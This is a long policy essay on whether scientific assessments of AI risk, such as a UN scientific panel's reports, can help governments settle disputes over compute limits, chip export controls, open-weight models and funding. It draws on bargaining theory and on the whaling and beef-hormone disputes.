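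The comparison covers less than three months, and the September brief came out only two days before the Security Council met, so officials had probably written most of the speeches before they could study it. Governments took more than two years to agree on a full phase-out of CFCs after the Ozone Trends Panel reported. Unchanged speeches in September are therefore weak evidence about the brief's eventual influence.

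So much else was happening that the panel's effect is impossible to isolate. OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face break-in in July, and on 12 September Amodei published an essay asking AI companies to slow down. The United States and China had already begun to discuss AI at the highest level. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) credits their presidents' meeting in May, six weeks before the panel's first report, with making the discussion of AI more pragmatic. The presidents were due to meet again soon after the General Assembly. Even if they had announced an agreement on AI that week, the panel's contribution would have been hard to judge.

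The speakers at the Security Council proposed measures that governments could accept without first settling the probability of catastrophe, even if one put it at 1% and another at 20%. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reported that Bengio wanted a common definition of AI incidents and a shared way to report them. Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted common standards for measuring what AI systems can do. Amodei proposed starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons.

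### The White House Accord

On 29 September, a week after rejecting international control, Trump announced a safety agreement with six American companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. They signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's new name for AI). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), published in Axios, describes the accord as a deliberately light-touch, one-page pact. It calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary, and Trump called it "morally binding", so a company faces no legal penalty for breaking it. The text does, however, mention possible future "laws or regulations".

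There is no sign that either panel shaped the accord. Basu presents it as the administration's response to a run of safety failures at AI companies, and does not mention the UN panel or the Safety Report. The use of outside evaluators resembles the independent scrutiny discussed in the UN panel's brief, but Amodei had asked for evaluators with full access to AI companies nine days before the brief came out. Outside evaluation is also common in other industries. Trump had publicly ridiculed warnings about AI a week before the signing, so he is unlikely to have been acting on the brief. The UN panel might have had some influence through the companies' safety staff, but the accord's contents are easy to explain without that influence.

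The people behind the accord openly disagreed about the danger. Amodei wanted the industry to slow down, Jensen Huang of Nvidia had called such fears overblown, and Trump had called the existential threat a hoax. They could all accept the accord because it required so little of them. Amodei called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. A weak agreement therefore does not require a shared risk estimate, at least between a government and companies in its own country. A pact that required the slowdown Amodei wanted would have forced the signatories to confront their disagreement.

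The accord's controls could make American AI safer, but they don't bind Chinese developers or give the Chinese government a right to see the auditors' findings.

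## Disputes over who gains and who pays

The six companies could sign the White House Accord without settling how much any of them would have to give up, but governments negotiating real limits on AI would have to settle how much each country gives up. Even if they all accepted the same estimate of the danger, each would want the limits that required it to give up the least.

### Bargaining among states that agree on the facts

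The political scientist Stephen Krasner made this argument about radio, satellites and telephones in *Global Communications and National Power* (1991). Economists use the term Pareto frontier for the set of deals that can't be changed to make one party better off without making another worse off. Much research on cooperation asked how states could reach the frontier, but Krasner argued that in communications they mostly fought over which point on it to choose. For example, every country gains from rules that stop radio signals interfering with one another, but when one country reserves a frequency, its neighbours can't use it.

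Krasner found that relative power explained the outcomes of these disputes better than information or knowledge did. Before the 1970s, states mainly wanted to avoid radio interference, so dividing up the spectrum caused little conflict. New technologies then gave some states new interests and more bargaining power, and states began to fight over their shares of the spectrum. Where power was very unequal and states also disagreed about basic principles, they created no common rules, and the stronger states did as they pleased. This happened with radio broadcasting and with remote sensing, the observation of the Earth from satellites.

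AI looks more like remote sensing than like the early radio spectrum, because states have unequal power and disagree about whether international rules are legitimate at all. But countries with satellites could ignore the objections of countries without them at little risk. A country that leads in AI could be harmed by an AI accident, whether its own or a rival's, so it has a reason to negotiate that the satellite powers lacked.

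Fearon (1998) argued in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* that states usually face two problems in turn, first choosing an agreement and then stopping one another from cheating on it. He therefore objected to classifying an issue as either a Battle of the Sexes or a Prisoner's Dilemma.

What eases one of these problems can worsen the other. If states expect to deal with each other for a long time, cheating is less tempting because the cheater would lose many years of cooperation. But the terms would also apply for many years, so each state has more reason to hold out for better ones. Fearon thought this made better sense of the early Cold War arms competition than earlier theories of cooperation did.

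States have more reason to hold out for better terms when a treaty will last longer. Suppose a treaty would give the state it favours a benefit of 3 a year and the other state 1 a year, while each gets nothing without a treaty. A state can accept the worse terms now, or hold out for a year and accept them then if its rival has not given in. If the arrangement ends two years from now, accepting at once brings a total of 2. Holding out brings 3 if the rival gives in and 1 if it doesn't, so holding out is better only if the chance of success is above 50%. If the arrangement ends in eleven years, accepting at once brings 11 and holding out brings either 30 or 10, so holding out is better if the chance of success is above 5%.

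Now suppose a scientific panel shows that each state loses 5 for every year without a treaty. In the eleven-year case, holding out is then worthwhile only if the chance of success is above 30%. The new estimate gives each state more reason to settle, as supporters of a panel would hope. But because its rival faces the same loss, each state also has more reason to expect the other to give in. The estimate may shorten the negotiations or encourage both sides to wait. Each state also has a motive to hide the worst terms it would accept, and scientists who study AI can't tell it what terms the other would accept.

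Shorter agreements lower the stakes of each round of negotiation, which is another reason for governments to revisit thresholds every two years. They work less well if one side expects to grow stronger. In *The Dark Side of the Future*, Tingley analysed bargaining in which a rising party can't credibly promise not to exploit its future strength. The more the other party values the future, the more reason it has to choose a wasteful conflict now. A country that leads in AI but expects a rival to catch up might likewise prefer to keep racing, because it would have to renegotiate any treaty from a weaker position.

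### Who has the computing power and the models

The UN panel's preliminary report gives governments a common set of figures on who leads.

| | United States | China | Rest of the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, 2025 | 75% | 15% | 10% |
| Notable AI models, 2025 | 59 | 35 | 13 |

The United States had five times as much of this computing power as China but produced only 1.7 times as many notable models. The two rows are not directly comparable, because the computing row covers only clusters that researchers know about, sorted by location, and the model row counts a modest model and a world-leading one equally. The difference still matters to negotiators, since a limit based on computing power would fall much more heavily on the United States than one based on the number of advanced models.

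The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI also found that single companies hold at least 80% of the world market at several steps in making AI chips. ASML in the Netherlands makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them, and Nvidia in the United States designs them. The panel cites a UN estimate that 118 countries, most of them in the global South, take no part in the main discussions of AI governance.

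Findings like these can sharpen a dispute by showing governments who is likely to lose. Any country can use the table to work out whether a proposed limit would preserve its lead or its disadvantage, and cite a UN panel if it objects. The Irish Examiner's headline when the report came out, *Rapid spread of AI may worsen global inequality, UN warns* (2026), was about the gap between countries, not loss of control. The panel called distribution "the unresolved core question" in the economics of AI.

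The argument predates the panel, however. In December 2024, before the first full Safety Report, China's UN ambassador, Fu Cong, told the Security Council that AI was not "a cake for a small group of people" (Zhang, 2024, *China’s envoy*). In September 2026 he told the Council that AI should not become a game for rich countries and rich people, according to Xinhua. Two international assessments had appeared in between, but his complaint had barely changed. The panel's figures probably gave such governments better evidence for what they already believed.

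### Limits on computing power or capability

On 21 September 2026 Finland and Norway launched a Call for Control of Frontier AI Models (the most advanced ones). They asked for testing before release, independent evaluation, common standards and work towards an international institution (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026, *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN*). Norway said that 22 leaders supported the call at its launch. Two days later the French foreign minister told the Security Council that AI's capabilities should grow no faster than people's ability to understand and control the risks (reported by Shang and Tan).

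Supporters of such a slowdown still have to decide whose development it would slow. Suppose scientists established that the world's AI computing power should fall by half, from 100 units to 50. If the units are divided according to the UN panel's shares, and no country in the rest of the world has more than 10, two very different rules would meet that target. The table also shows a freeze, which would stop growth but not reduce the total.

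| Rule | United States | China | Rest of the world | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze at present levels | 75 | 15 | 10 | 100 |
| Every country halves its computing power | 37.5 | 7.5 | 5 | 50 |
| Ceiling of 25 units per country | 25 | 15 | 10 | 50 |

If every country halved its computing power, the United States would keep its five-to-one advantage over China. The ceiling would cut American computing power by two-thirds and leave China's unchanged. China and others could also add computing power until they reached the ceiling, so the total would gradually rise again unless the parties lowered the ceiling. A scientist who was certain that 50 units was the safe total would have no scientific reason to prefer one rule to the other.

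Most proposals would limit the computing used in a single training run, not a country's total. A smaller power could then train models as large as the leader's, but the leader could still run more experiments and more copies of each model. A computing limit would also favor developers who get more out of each chip, while a limit on what models can do would not give them that advantage.

Governments outside the two leading powers have defended their own stake in AI. Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, said his country took calls to slow frontier AI seriously, but that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping." India's foreign minister defended each nation's right to develop its own models. Nigeria's vice-president said, "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia", and listed what AI could do for health, education and farming.

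A better risk estimate would probably affect these governments differently. Pakistan objected to the terms of a slowdown, so stronger evidence of danger would not remove its objection. Nigeria's word "paranoia" suggests that it doubts the danger, and strong evidence might reduce that doubt. But Nigeria would still want the hospitals and schools to benefit, and a freeze would keep its computing power very low.

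The United States has the most to lose from a ceiling. Michael Kratsios, its representative at the September meeting, said that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). In the two-state example, a high enough estimate would make restraint the better choice even for a state with a large prize to win, so evidence could change American policy. But even if evidence persuaded the United States to accept some limit, it would still prefer equal percentage cuts to a ceiling.

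The speeches that Jahangir and Hendrix collected include no clear case of a government dropping its opposition to limits because of an assessment. Pakistan's qualified support for pacing comes closest. Dar spoke two days after the UN panel released its September brief, but the break-in the brief described was already public, and nothing shows what Pakistan thought about pacing before then.

### Chip export controls

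The United States began restricting China's access to the most advanced AI chips in October 2022 and has revised the rules several times since. The restrictions are possible because the supply chain is concentrated. If dozens of countries could make such chips, the United States and a few partners could not keep them from anyone.

The two governments seem to largely agree about some of the dangers. In March 2026 Fu Cong warned that AI and synthetic biology could help spread weapons of mass destruction, as China Daily (2026) reported. In the same speech he condemned the abuse of export controls "under the guise of national security or non-proliferation". He was speaking about export controls in general, not only those on chips, but the speech shows that a government can accept a danger and still reject a remedy whose burden falls mainly on itself.

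Chinese leaders made the same objection later in the year. *Xi offers AI olive branch to the world* (Ng and Chan, 2026) reports that President Xi Jinping criticised the "overstretching" of national security in July. In September Fu said that exclusive "small circles" in technology would slow progress and split the world into incompatible systems, which would create a security risk. American officials could answer that China is a military rival and that the chips would strengthen its armed forces. An assessment body might estimate how much the controls slow Chinese developers, but it can't say how large an advantage the United States is entitled to keep.

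If both governments came to see AI as more dangerous, their positions could even harden. Washington would have more reason to keep the best chips from a rival it distrusts, and China would have more reason not to rely on American suppliers for a technology it may need for its defence. Asia Times (2026) described a consensus among Chinese commentators that further controls would only push the country's companies towards self-sufficiency. Its sources were commentators and state media, not officials, and they had an interest in presenting the controls as futile.

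A lower estimate of the risk would not settle the matter either. Officials who want to preserve a military lead would still want the controls if AI proved perfectly safe, and might want them even more, because a safe technology is easier to use in weapons.

The US and Chinese presidents agreed in May 2026 to start a government dialogue on AI, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026). By October, the Center on International Cooperation was describing "a narrow US–China deal on AI incidents". *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) had recommended a more modest start, a non-negotiated exchange of technical best practices. The exchange would focus on shared risks such as cyberattacks and unreliable systems, and leave out export controls, open-source policy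 and access to American models.

That is sensible advice for starting a conversation, particularly since an earlier US–Chinese meeting on AI in Geneva in 2024 had stalled. Technical experts can compare ways of testing a model without deciding who may buy chips. But the excluded subjects are the most valuable things the two countries could trade. If talks leave them out, the two countries can still improve safety practice, but they will have trouble agreeing on limits that burden one side more than the other.

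### Open-weight models

A model's weights are the numbers that determine how it responds. The developer of an open-weight model publishes them, so anyone can download, run and change the model. Chinese companies develop many of the leading open-weight models, while the leading American companies mostly keep the weights of their best models private.

Both assessments treat open-weight models as useful and hard to control. The UN panel sees a "sovereignty advantage" for countries that use them, because sensitive data can stay in the country and the developer can't withdraw access. But users can remove the safeguards, and the developer can't see or stop what they do. The panel rates a developer's ability to prevent misuse as "almost none" for open models and as the highest available, "but currently insufficient", for closed ones. In the Safety Report, Bengio and colleagues likewise find that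 open weights help people with fewer resources, but that nobody can recall them after release.

The dispute is over who should bear the losses from a restriction. China presents its openness as a service to others. Its vice-minister of science and technology promoted an open-source approach at a UN meeting on capacity-building in May, according to China Daily's *China Calls for Stronger Intl Cooperation on AI* (2026). A ban on publishing the most capable weights would hurt Chinese developers and the many countries that could not build such models themselves. American companies that sell access to closed models would gain customers.

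Tech Policy Press' *How the US and China Can Step Back From the Battle* suggests using a safety test to certify all models, including Chinese open ones, instead of banning open models. Cloud companies and sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face could host a foreign open model only if it passed. China might adopt a similar system or rely on the American one. Even if the tests were entirely technical, a country that certifies its rival's products gains power over their sale, so China would have good reason to ask for a joint test or for American models to face a Chinese one.

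Better evidence is more likely to change positions on open models than on chips or computing limits. An open model that gave real help to someone making a pathogen would endanger China along with everyone else, and Fu has already called for joint action against terrorists who misuse AI. If evaluators showed that a particular model gave such help, the finding would concern one identifiable model and a decision that the developer had not yet made. Governments would need to agree only on what the model could do and how much danger to accept, not on the probability of human extinction. Clear evidence that open models add little to what people can find on the internet could also help, by weakening the case for restrictions.

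Evidence of danger has already changed how companies release AI models. In April 2026, according to the UN panel, AI developers and large technology and financial institutions began using new models to find flaws in widely used software. Within weeks the models had found many previously unknown flaws, including one that had been in the OpenBSD operating system for 27 years. The developers then restricted the models to selected organisations instead of releasing them to the public.

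That decision reduced one danger but created a dispute over access. Hospitals and power companies around the world run the same flawed software, but only the selected organisations can use the best tools to check it. The UN panel noted that fair access to such tools, particularly for developing economies, was becoming an international policy question. Publishing the weights would have given the tool to every attacker as well as every defender.

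### Money and capacity for developing countries

Governments broadly agree that poorer countries need help with AI, and the General Assembly adopted a resolution on capacity-building by consensus. Speaking there in September 2026, the prime minister of the Democratic Republic of the Congo said that "the digital divide cannot become an intelligence divide", and her counterpart from Bangladesh used nearly the same words. Governments disagree about how much richer countries should pay and whether recipients will get a say in the rules.

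Secretary-General Guterres has proposed a Global Fund on AI and in February 2026 set its target at $3 billion. The Congolese prime minister had endorsed a capacity-building fund in September, when it was still a proposal. If the fund reached its target and divided the money equally among the 118 countries outside the main governance discussions, each would get about $25 million. That could pay for training, local data and some rented computing power, but even the whole fund would not pay for one of the largest AI data centres.

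However, countries may not need such a data centre. UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building* summarises a brief that the UN panel published in November. The panel found that developing frontier models was only one of several ways to build AI capacity, and that task-specific systems had already brought documented benefits in health and agriculture. An assessment can therefore ease a distribution problem by finding cheaper ways to meet a need, much as the experts on CFC substitutes did for ozone.

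Cheaper tools would not give these countries more influence, though, even if they received every tool that the November brief recommends. Barbados' prime minister, Mia Mottley, wants rules "that every State has had the opportunity to shape". The UN panel similarly found that countries which rely on foreign models and cloud services may gain access to AI while losing practical control over its standards and safeguards.

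A higher estimate of catastrophic risk would not make training cheaper or computing power easier to obtain. It could make donors more generous if they saw weak capacity abroad as a danger to themselves. The UN panel found that models are more likely to produce unsafe answers in languages with little training data. Someone seeking help with a cyberattack could exploit that weakness from any country. A donor that accepted this finding would have a selfish reason to pay for safety tests in those languages, but not necessarily for the hospitals and farms that recipients care about more.

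### Can payments settle the disputes?

One could reasonably reply that none of these disputes need block an agreement once states accept the danger, because the winners can compensate the losers. The two-deal example supports this. Failing to agree cost each state 25, so agreement was worth 50 to them together. If the state that did better paid the other 4, both would end up with 0 and have no reason to fight over which deal to choose. A higher risk estimate makes agreement more valuable and so increases the amount available for compensation.

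But the states would still have to negotiate the payment. The favoured state would gain from the deal even if it paid 28, and the other would gain even if it received nothing, so each has a reason to hold out for a better payment, as in Fearon's model. Money still makes compromise easier, because negotiators can settle on an amount in between instead of having to choose one of two treaties.

Who would pay whom is a bigger difficulty for AI. Under the ozone agreement, rich countries paid poorer ones to join. The governments calling most strongly for limits on AI are mostly European, while the United States and China host 90% of the known computing power. Any payment Finland and Norway could offer the United States would be tiny compared with what American companies expect to earn. Paying developing countries to limit AI would cost much less, but their restraint would reduce the danger very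 little at present. It would matter more later if developers could escape a limit by moving their data centres abroad.

States could also offer technology as compensation. In the most obvious bargain between the leading powers, the United States would relax its chip controls in return for China accepting limits. But the chips would make China better able to race if the deal collapsed. They would also shift future bargaining power towards China, and in Tingley's model, this kind of shift makes a leading state reluctant to settle.

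The UN panel mentions cheaper access to models and credits for computing power as possible help for local developers. A supplier can withdraw both if the recipient breaks an agreement, which makes them safer to offer than chips but may also make recipients value them less. The panel observed that wider access to computing power would weaken the "coercive power" of cutting it off, but help that the supplier can cancel at any time would preserve that power.

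States are already linking AI to other issues, but not to secure restraint. Congo and South Africa both tied their demands on AI to their critical minerals, which gives them something to trade. Pakistan supported a China-led initiative on AI cooperation, according to Geo News' *Pakistan urges human control over AI, warns against technological exclusion* (2026). Like Pax Silica, these arrangements trade technology and investment for materials or loyalty. Neither leading power appears to have publicly offered a concession on chips or computing power in return for limits on dangerous AI.

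The offers so far are therefore too small, or aimed at the wrong states, to settle the largest of these disputes. This does not fully test the reply, because it assumes that the states have already accepted the danger, and President Trump has not. If he did, larger offers could follow, as the ozone fund followed the Trends Panel's findings.

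## Disputes over values that evidence cannot settle

Chips and money can compensate a government for slower growth, but not easily for accepting something it believes is wrong. Two governments with different values can also draw opposite conclusions from the same scientific report without either making a mistake.

### How more science can prolong a dispute

Sarewitz (2004), in *How science makes environmental controversies worse*, blamed an "excess of objectivity". Climate change, for example, affects weather, farming, energy, health and economic growth, and each has its own specialists. They produce more sound findings than anyone can combine into one complete picture. Everyone has to select from these findings, so each side can build a case from true facts.

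One of Sarewitz's examples is an experiment to measure global warming by timing sound waves as they crossed the ocean. Biologists feared the noise would harm whales. A study by the US National Research Council could neither confirm the harm nor rule it out. The oceanographers took the study as permission to go ahead, while the biologists thought it vindicated them.

Even a simple count can depend on a choice that is not scientific. In the US presidential election of 2000, George W. Bush's certified lead in Florida was 537 votes out of almost six million, and officials had left out more than 175,000 ballots that seemed to show no vote or more than one. A later unofficial recount found that either candidate could have won, depending on the rule for a valid ballot, and no improvement in counting could have settled which rule to use. The courts ended the dispute in 36 days without establishing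 the true total.

Sarewitz concluded that politics has to settle the conflict over values before science can help much. When he wrote, satellites and surface thermometers disagreed about how fast the Earth was warming, and he predicted that resolving the discrepancy would not end the political fight. Scientists largely resolved it within two years, and the fight continued. But he drew his cases from long-lasting controversies and left out disputes that evidence ended quickly. His conclusion is also too strong for ozone, where governments tightened the treaty as the science improved.

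### When information can decide

In *The Honest Broker* (2007), the political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. distinguishes these cases by contrasting "tornado politics" with "abortion politics". Pannell Discussions' *Tornado politics and abortion politics* (2007) illustrates the first with people in a building as a tornado approaches. They can stay in the basement, which is fairly safe, or run to a shelter, which is safer if they get there in time. Everyone wants to survive, so a good forecast can settle which option to choose. In a dispute over abortion, people disagree about what is right, and each side mostly uses facts to justify a position it already holds.

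Most disputes fall in between, and many that seem to be about values shrink when the consequences become clear. Suppose one person opposes a lower speed limit because she values freedom, and another supports it because he values safety. If the lower limit turns out to save no lives, he loses his reason to support it, and they can agree to keep the current limit even though their values still differ.

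The Cultural Cognition Project's *Key Insight* (2015) supports part of this reply. It points out that whether buried nuclear waste is safe, whether the death penalty deters crime and whether invasive surveillance helps against terrorism are separate factual questions. A person's answer to one should not predict their answer to another, yet people who share cultural commitments tend to give the same set of answers. Some of what looks like a clash of values must therefore be factual error, but if people choose their facts to fit their group, they may not accept a correction.

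Pielke thought advisory panels could help, as long as they included scientists from opposing sides. His September 2006 column described how interest groups had each assembled their own experts on whether global warming was strengthening hurricanes. The climate scientist Kerry Emanuel and nine colleagues from both camps then issued a joint statement. They still disagreed about warming's effect on hurricanes, but they agreed that the main hurricane problem in the United States was the growing population and wealth on vulnerable coasts. Most of the media ignored them. An AI panel could likewise look for measures that make sense whichever side is right about a disputed risk.

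### Whaling: an agreed method that nobody used

In 1982 the International Whaling Commission voted to suspend commercial whaling from the 1985–86 season. The commission's *The 'moratorium'* attributes the decision partly to scientific uncertainty, which made it hard to agree on catch limits, and partly to different attitudes to whaling itself. The rule set all commercial catch limits at zero but required the commission to consider other limits by 1990. *The Truth about the Commercial Whaling Moratorium* (Morishita, 2013) quotes Britain's 1981 statement that it had in mind "a moratorium and not a permanent ban".

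The whaling commission's scientists spent more than eight years designing a cautious way to set catch limits. It would allow no hunting of any whale population below 54% of its original size, according to The Independent's *Head of whaling body quits over 'political move'*. The scientific committee backed the method unanimously, but the commission declined to adopt it in 1993. The committee's chairman, Philip Hammond, resigned, saying that the reasons "were nothing to do with science, they were political". A British minister told Parliament that the main aim of Britain and its allies had been to keep the whaling moratorium (Hansard, 1993).

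A year later the commission accepted the method as the main scientific part of a future management scheme. But the International Whaling Commission's *Resolution on the Revised Management Scheme* (1994) barred its use until members had also agreed on inspection and other rules. Talks on these rules reached an impasse in 2006. Mongabay's *International Whaling Commission rejects push to revive commercial whaling* (2026) reported that the latest attempt to reopen the way to commercial whaling failed at a meeting in Hobart in October 2026.

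Some of this dispute was clearly about values. In 1994 the commission also banned commercial whaling in the Southern Ocean "irrespective of the conservation status" of the whales, so no finding about their numbers could lift that ban. But members also argued about who would pay for observers and how to detect cheating. The Soviet Union had secretly killed many more whales than it reported, so they had reason to worry about cheating. Morishita, who defends whaling, says its opponents added a new condition whenever its supporters accepted one. It is hard to tell how many opponents wanted better inspection and how many wanted a permanent ban.

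Under a compromise that failed in 2010, the commission would have accepted some whaling for ten years, and the whaling countries would have killed substantially fewer whales. Many opponents of whaling rejected it, which suggests that they cared about not approving of whaling as well as about the number of whales killed, though some may simply have feared criticism at home.

The scientists removed one obstacle by developing a safe way to set catch limits. Britain and others had cited scientific gaps when they argued for the whaling moratorium, so an observer in 1982 might reasonably have expected better science to end it. The extent of the other obstacles became clear only after the scientists had finished.

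### Beef hormones: a ruling that left the science open

The transatlantic dispute over hormone-treated beef seems a better case for scientific panels. Koremenos and colleagues wrote that a WTO panel resolved the scientific uncertainty by ruling that the hormones posed no threat to health, but the rulings were narrower than that.

The European ban covered meat from cattle given any of six growth hormones. In WTO's *EC Measures Concerning Meat and Meat Products (Hormones)* (1997), the panel that heard the US complaint found that the ban was not based on international standards, did not rest on a risk assessment, and treated similar risks differently without good reason. The Appellate Body, which hears appeals on points of law, overturned the first and third findings in WTO's *EC Measures Concerning Meat and Meat Products (Hormones)* (1998). It upheld the second because the studies Europe had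 submitted did not reasonably support a ban, but neither body ruled that the hormones were safe. The Appellate Body also confirmed that a country may choose a higher level of protection than international standards provide.

The European Union kept the ban. In 1999 the United States and Canada won permission to retaliate with duties of 100% on European exports worth US$116.8 million and C$11.3 million, according to The Cattle Site's *WTO Dispute on Hormone-treated Meat*. The EU commissioned more research, and in 2003 it adopted a directive that permanently banned one hormone, oestradiol-17β, which its scientists considered a cause of cancer, and provisionally banned the other five. The Appellate Body examined the new ban in 2008 and could not determine whether it was legal.

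More research had strengthened Europe's case for the policy it already had, as Sarewitz would have expected, but the two sides still eased the dispute in 2009 with a trade. Europe opened a duty-free quota for beef from untreated cattle, and the United States scaled back its sanctions. Despite their different values, they could make this trade without agreeing about the hormones or about whether Europe was protecting its consumers or its farmers.

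### What three governments want from AI

The EU's AI Act of 2024, China's 2023 rules for generative AI and recent US executive orders set out different aims. The table compares these and a few related official texts.

| Subject | European Union | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surveillance | Bans most live facial recognition by police in public places, with exceptions for serious crimes and threats | Allows facial recognition in public places for public security, and restricts other uses | Has no general federal law on facial recognition, though some states and cities restrict police use |
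| Political speech | Treats AI meant to influence how people vote as high-risk | Requires generative AI to uphold "core socialist values" and bars content that incites subversion | Tells federal agencies to buy only language models that are ideologically neutral |
| Human oversight | Requires that people can oversee and stop high-risk systems | Calls for AI to remain under human control | Requires human oversight of high-impact uses by federal agencies |
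| Precaution and speed | Requires checks before high-risk systems go on sale | Gives development and security equal weight, but requires a security assessment before the launch of services that could sway public opinion | Makes it policy to strengthen American dominance in AI and remove barriers to it |

The widest gap is over political speech. A chatbot that refuses to discuss the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square satisfies Chinese regulators, but American officials would call it censored. This difference also affects technical tests. Chinese standards for testing generative AI list political content as a safety risk. When the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluated models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in 2025, it checked how often they repeated Communist Party narratives as well as how easily attackers could misuse them. Before accepting each other's safety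 tests, the two countries would have to decide whether political answers count as a safety issue.

The EU and China differ less over surveillance than they appear to. The EU lets police use live facial recognition to find a missing child or prevent a terrorist attack, and it exempts national security from the AI Act. China limits how private companies may use facial data. Both want to catch dangerous criminals, but they disagree about how much power the police should have over everyone else and whether organising a protest should make someone a suspect.

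None of the three is cautious about everything. China checks chatbots before release partly because it fears political unrest. The Trump administration wants speed, but in June 2026 it asked developers for early access to their most advanced models. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems by up to 16 months, so there is also a limit to what Europe will give up for caution. Official texts also leave out how strictly officials apply them and whether citizens agree with them.

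### Different goals and different tolerance for risk

Governments that want the same outcome may still accept different amounts of risk in exchange for other benefits. Suppose a testing rule would lower the chance of a serious AI accident by two percentage points, but each of two states would lose 4 units of value from delayed benefits. The first state counts an accident as a loss of 100 units, so it values the lower risk at 2 units and refuses the rule. The second counts an accident as a loss of 300 units, so it values the lower risk at 6 units and accepts.

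Evidence can end this dispute without changing either state's values. If researchers found that the rule lowered the risk by five points, the rule would be worth 5 to the first state and 15 to the second, and both would accept it. If it lowered the risk by only one point, both would refuse it. A state that is less cautious, like one with more to gain from racing, needs stronger evidence to hold back.

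When one government wants an outcome that another wants to prevent, evidence that a technology achieves it more often than expected widens their disagreement. For example, one government might count each protest organiser identified by a piece of software as a gain of 1, while the other counts it as a loss of 1. If evaluators find that the software identifies 90 organisers out of 100, instead of the expected 60, its value rises from 60 to 90 for the first government and falls from −60 to −90 for the second. The gap between their valuations grows from 120 to 180.

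Governments mostly share a goal in the dispute over precaution and speed, since none of them wants a catastrophic accident. In much of the dispute over political speech, their goals differ. But an agreement on dangerous AI would not have to cover political speech, just as the beef deal did not have to settle whether the hormones were safe. Different goals mainly hinder a broad agreement on what AI should be used for.

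### Value judgements inside the assessments

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI describes its mandate as "strictly scientific, non-political". Yet its preliminary report covers only some of the most pressing opportunities and risks, and no measurement can determine which are most pressing. A panel that cared most about economic growth might have given more space to the downsides of slow adoption.

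The panel's choice of words also reflects values. Whether AI is becoming concentrated is a factual question, but the panel assumes that democratic accountability is good when it warns of "authoritarian capture". It also defines good jobs as ones with fair pay, autonomy for workers and a path to dignity. Many readers will share these values, and the UN has endorsed similar ones for decades, but a one-party state could accept every figure in the report without accepting that its own system of government is a risk.

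In *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) argues that the panel's definition of AI is political because it makes AI seem to act by itself and draws attention away from the companies that build it. In 2019 the OECD defined an AI system as one that pursues "human-defined objectives". Its 2023 revision dropped "human-defined", and so did the AI Act, although the Act still describes AI as "designed to operate" with some autonomy. The UN panel's definition describes AI as systems that "perceive, learn and act" and mentions neither objectives nor design.

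Salvaggio is right that the UN panel chose to define AI without mentioning developers, but he probably exaggerates the effect of that choice. The AI Act's definition does not mention developers either, yet the Act gives them extensive legal duties. The panel also identifies decisions about design and deployment as the main drivers of some harms, as he acknowledges. His stronger complaint is that the panel mostly illustrates harms with language models and benefits with other kinds of AI. One of its leading examples of a benefit is AlphaFold, a specialised system that has predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins. A rule that slowed the development of general-purpose chatbots might have little effect on systems like AlphaFold, so the examples could make the trade-off between safety and benefits look harsher than it is.

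The report is also broad enough to give both sides evidence to cite, much as Sarewitz would predict. A government that wants to move quickly on AI can cite the three million researchers who use AlphaFold's predictions, while one that wants caution can cite the finding that nothing guarantees AI agents will follow instructions, and both would be quoting the panel correctly. The panel could not avoid this by leaving out values, because it would then have no way to decide what to include, but it could state which findings depend on value judgements.

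### Goals that rivals share

Governments that disagree about democracy still agree about some dangers, most clearly the danger of terrorists and other private groups getting biological weapons. The United States, China, Russia and every EU member belong to the Biological Weapons Convention. In 2004 the UN Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1540, which requires all states to stop private groups from acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. In September 2025 Trump told the General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the convention.

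For an assessment body, whether a particular model gives a novice substantial help in making a pathogen is a question like the path of the tornado. All these governments would want to know the answer, and a clear one could change what they do. They might still disagree about how much useful biology to give up for safety, but that is a difference in how much risk they tolerate, which strong enough evidence can overcome.

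In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping also agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. They could agree on this without accepting each other's views on censorship or police power because an accidental nuclear war would be a disaster for both countries.

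## Doubts about rivals' intentions and hidden conduct

Biden and Xi had no way to check each other's promise about nuclear weapons. The United States cannot inspect China's chain of command to see what part software plays in it, and would not let Chinese officials inspect its own. The promise was still worth making, because neither country would gain much by breaking it. Limits on AI development would be harder to trust, since a state that broke them in secret might pull ahead. A government considering such limits has to judge what its rival wants and be able to find out what its rival is doing.

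### The security dilemma

States that want only to be safe can still end up threatening each other. In *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* (1978), the political scientist Robert Jervis explained that many of the steps that make one state safer make others less safe. If a country enlarges its army to guard a border, its neighbour sees an army that could cross the border and enlarges its own. Both then spend more without becoming safer.

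Jervis argued that the security dilemma is worst when attacking is easier than defending and nobody can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. If states can tell them apart, a peaceful state can show its intentions by buying only defensive weapons.

AI fits the worst case fairly well. A model that finds flaws in software can help its owner repair its own networks or break into someone else's, and a foreign observer who counts the chips cannot tell which the owner is doing. Whether AI favours attackers is less clear, since defenders can use the same models. But governments that believe a small lead could become decisive will act as though waiting is dangerous.

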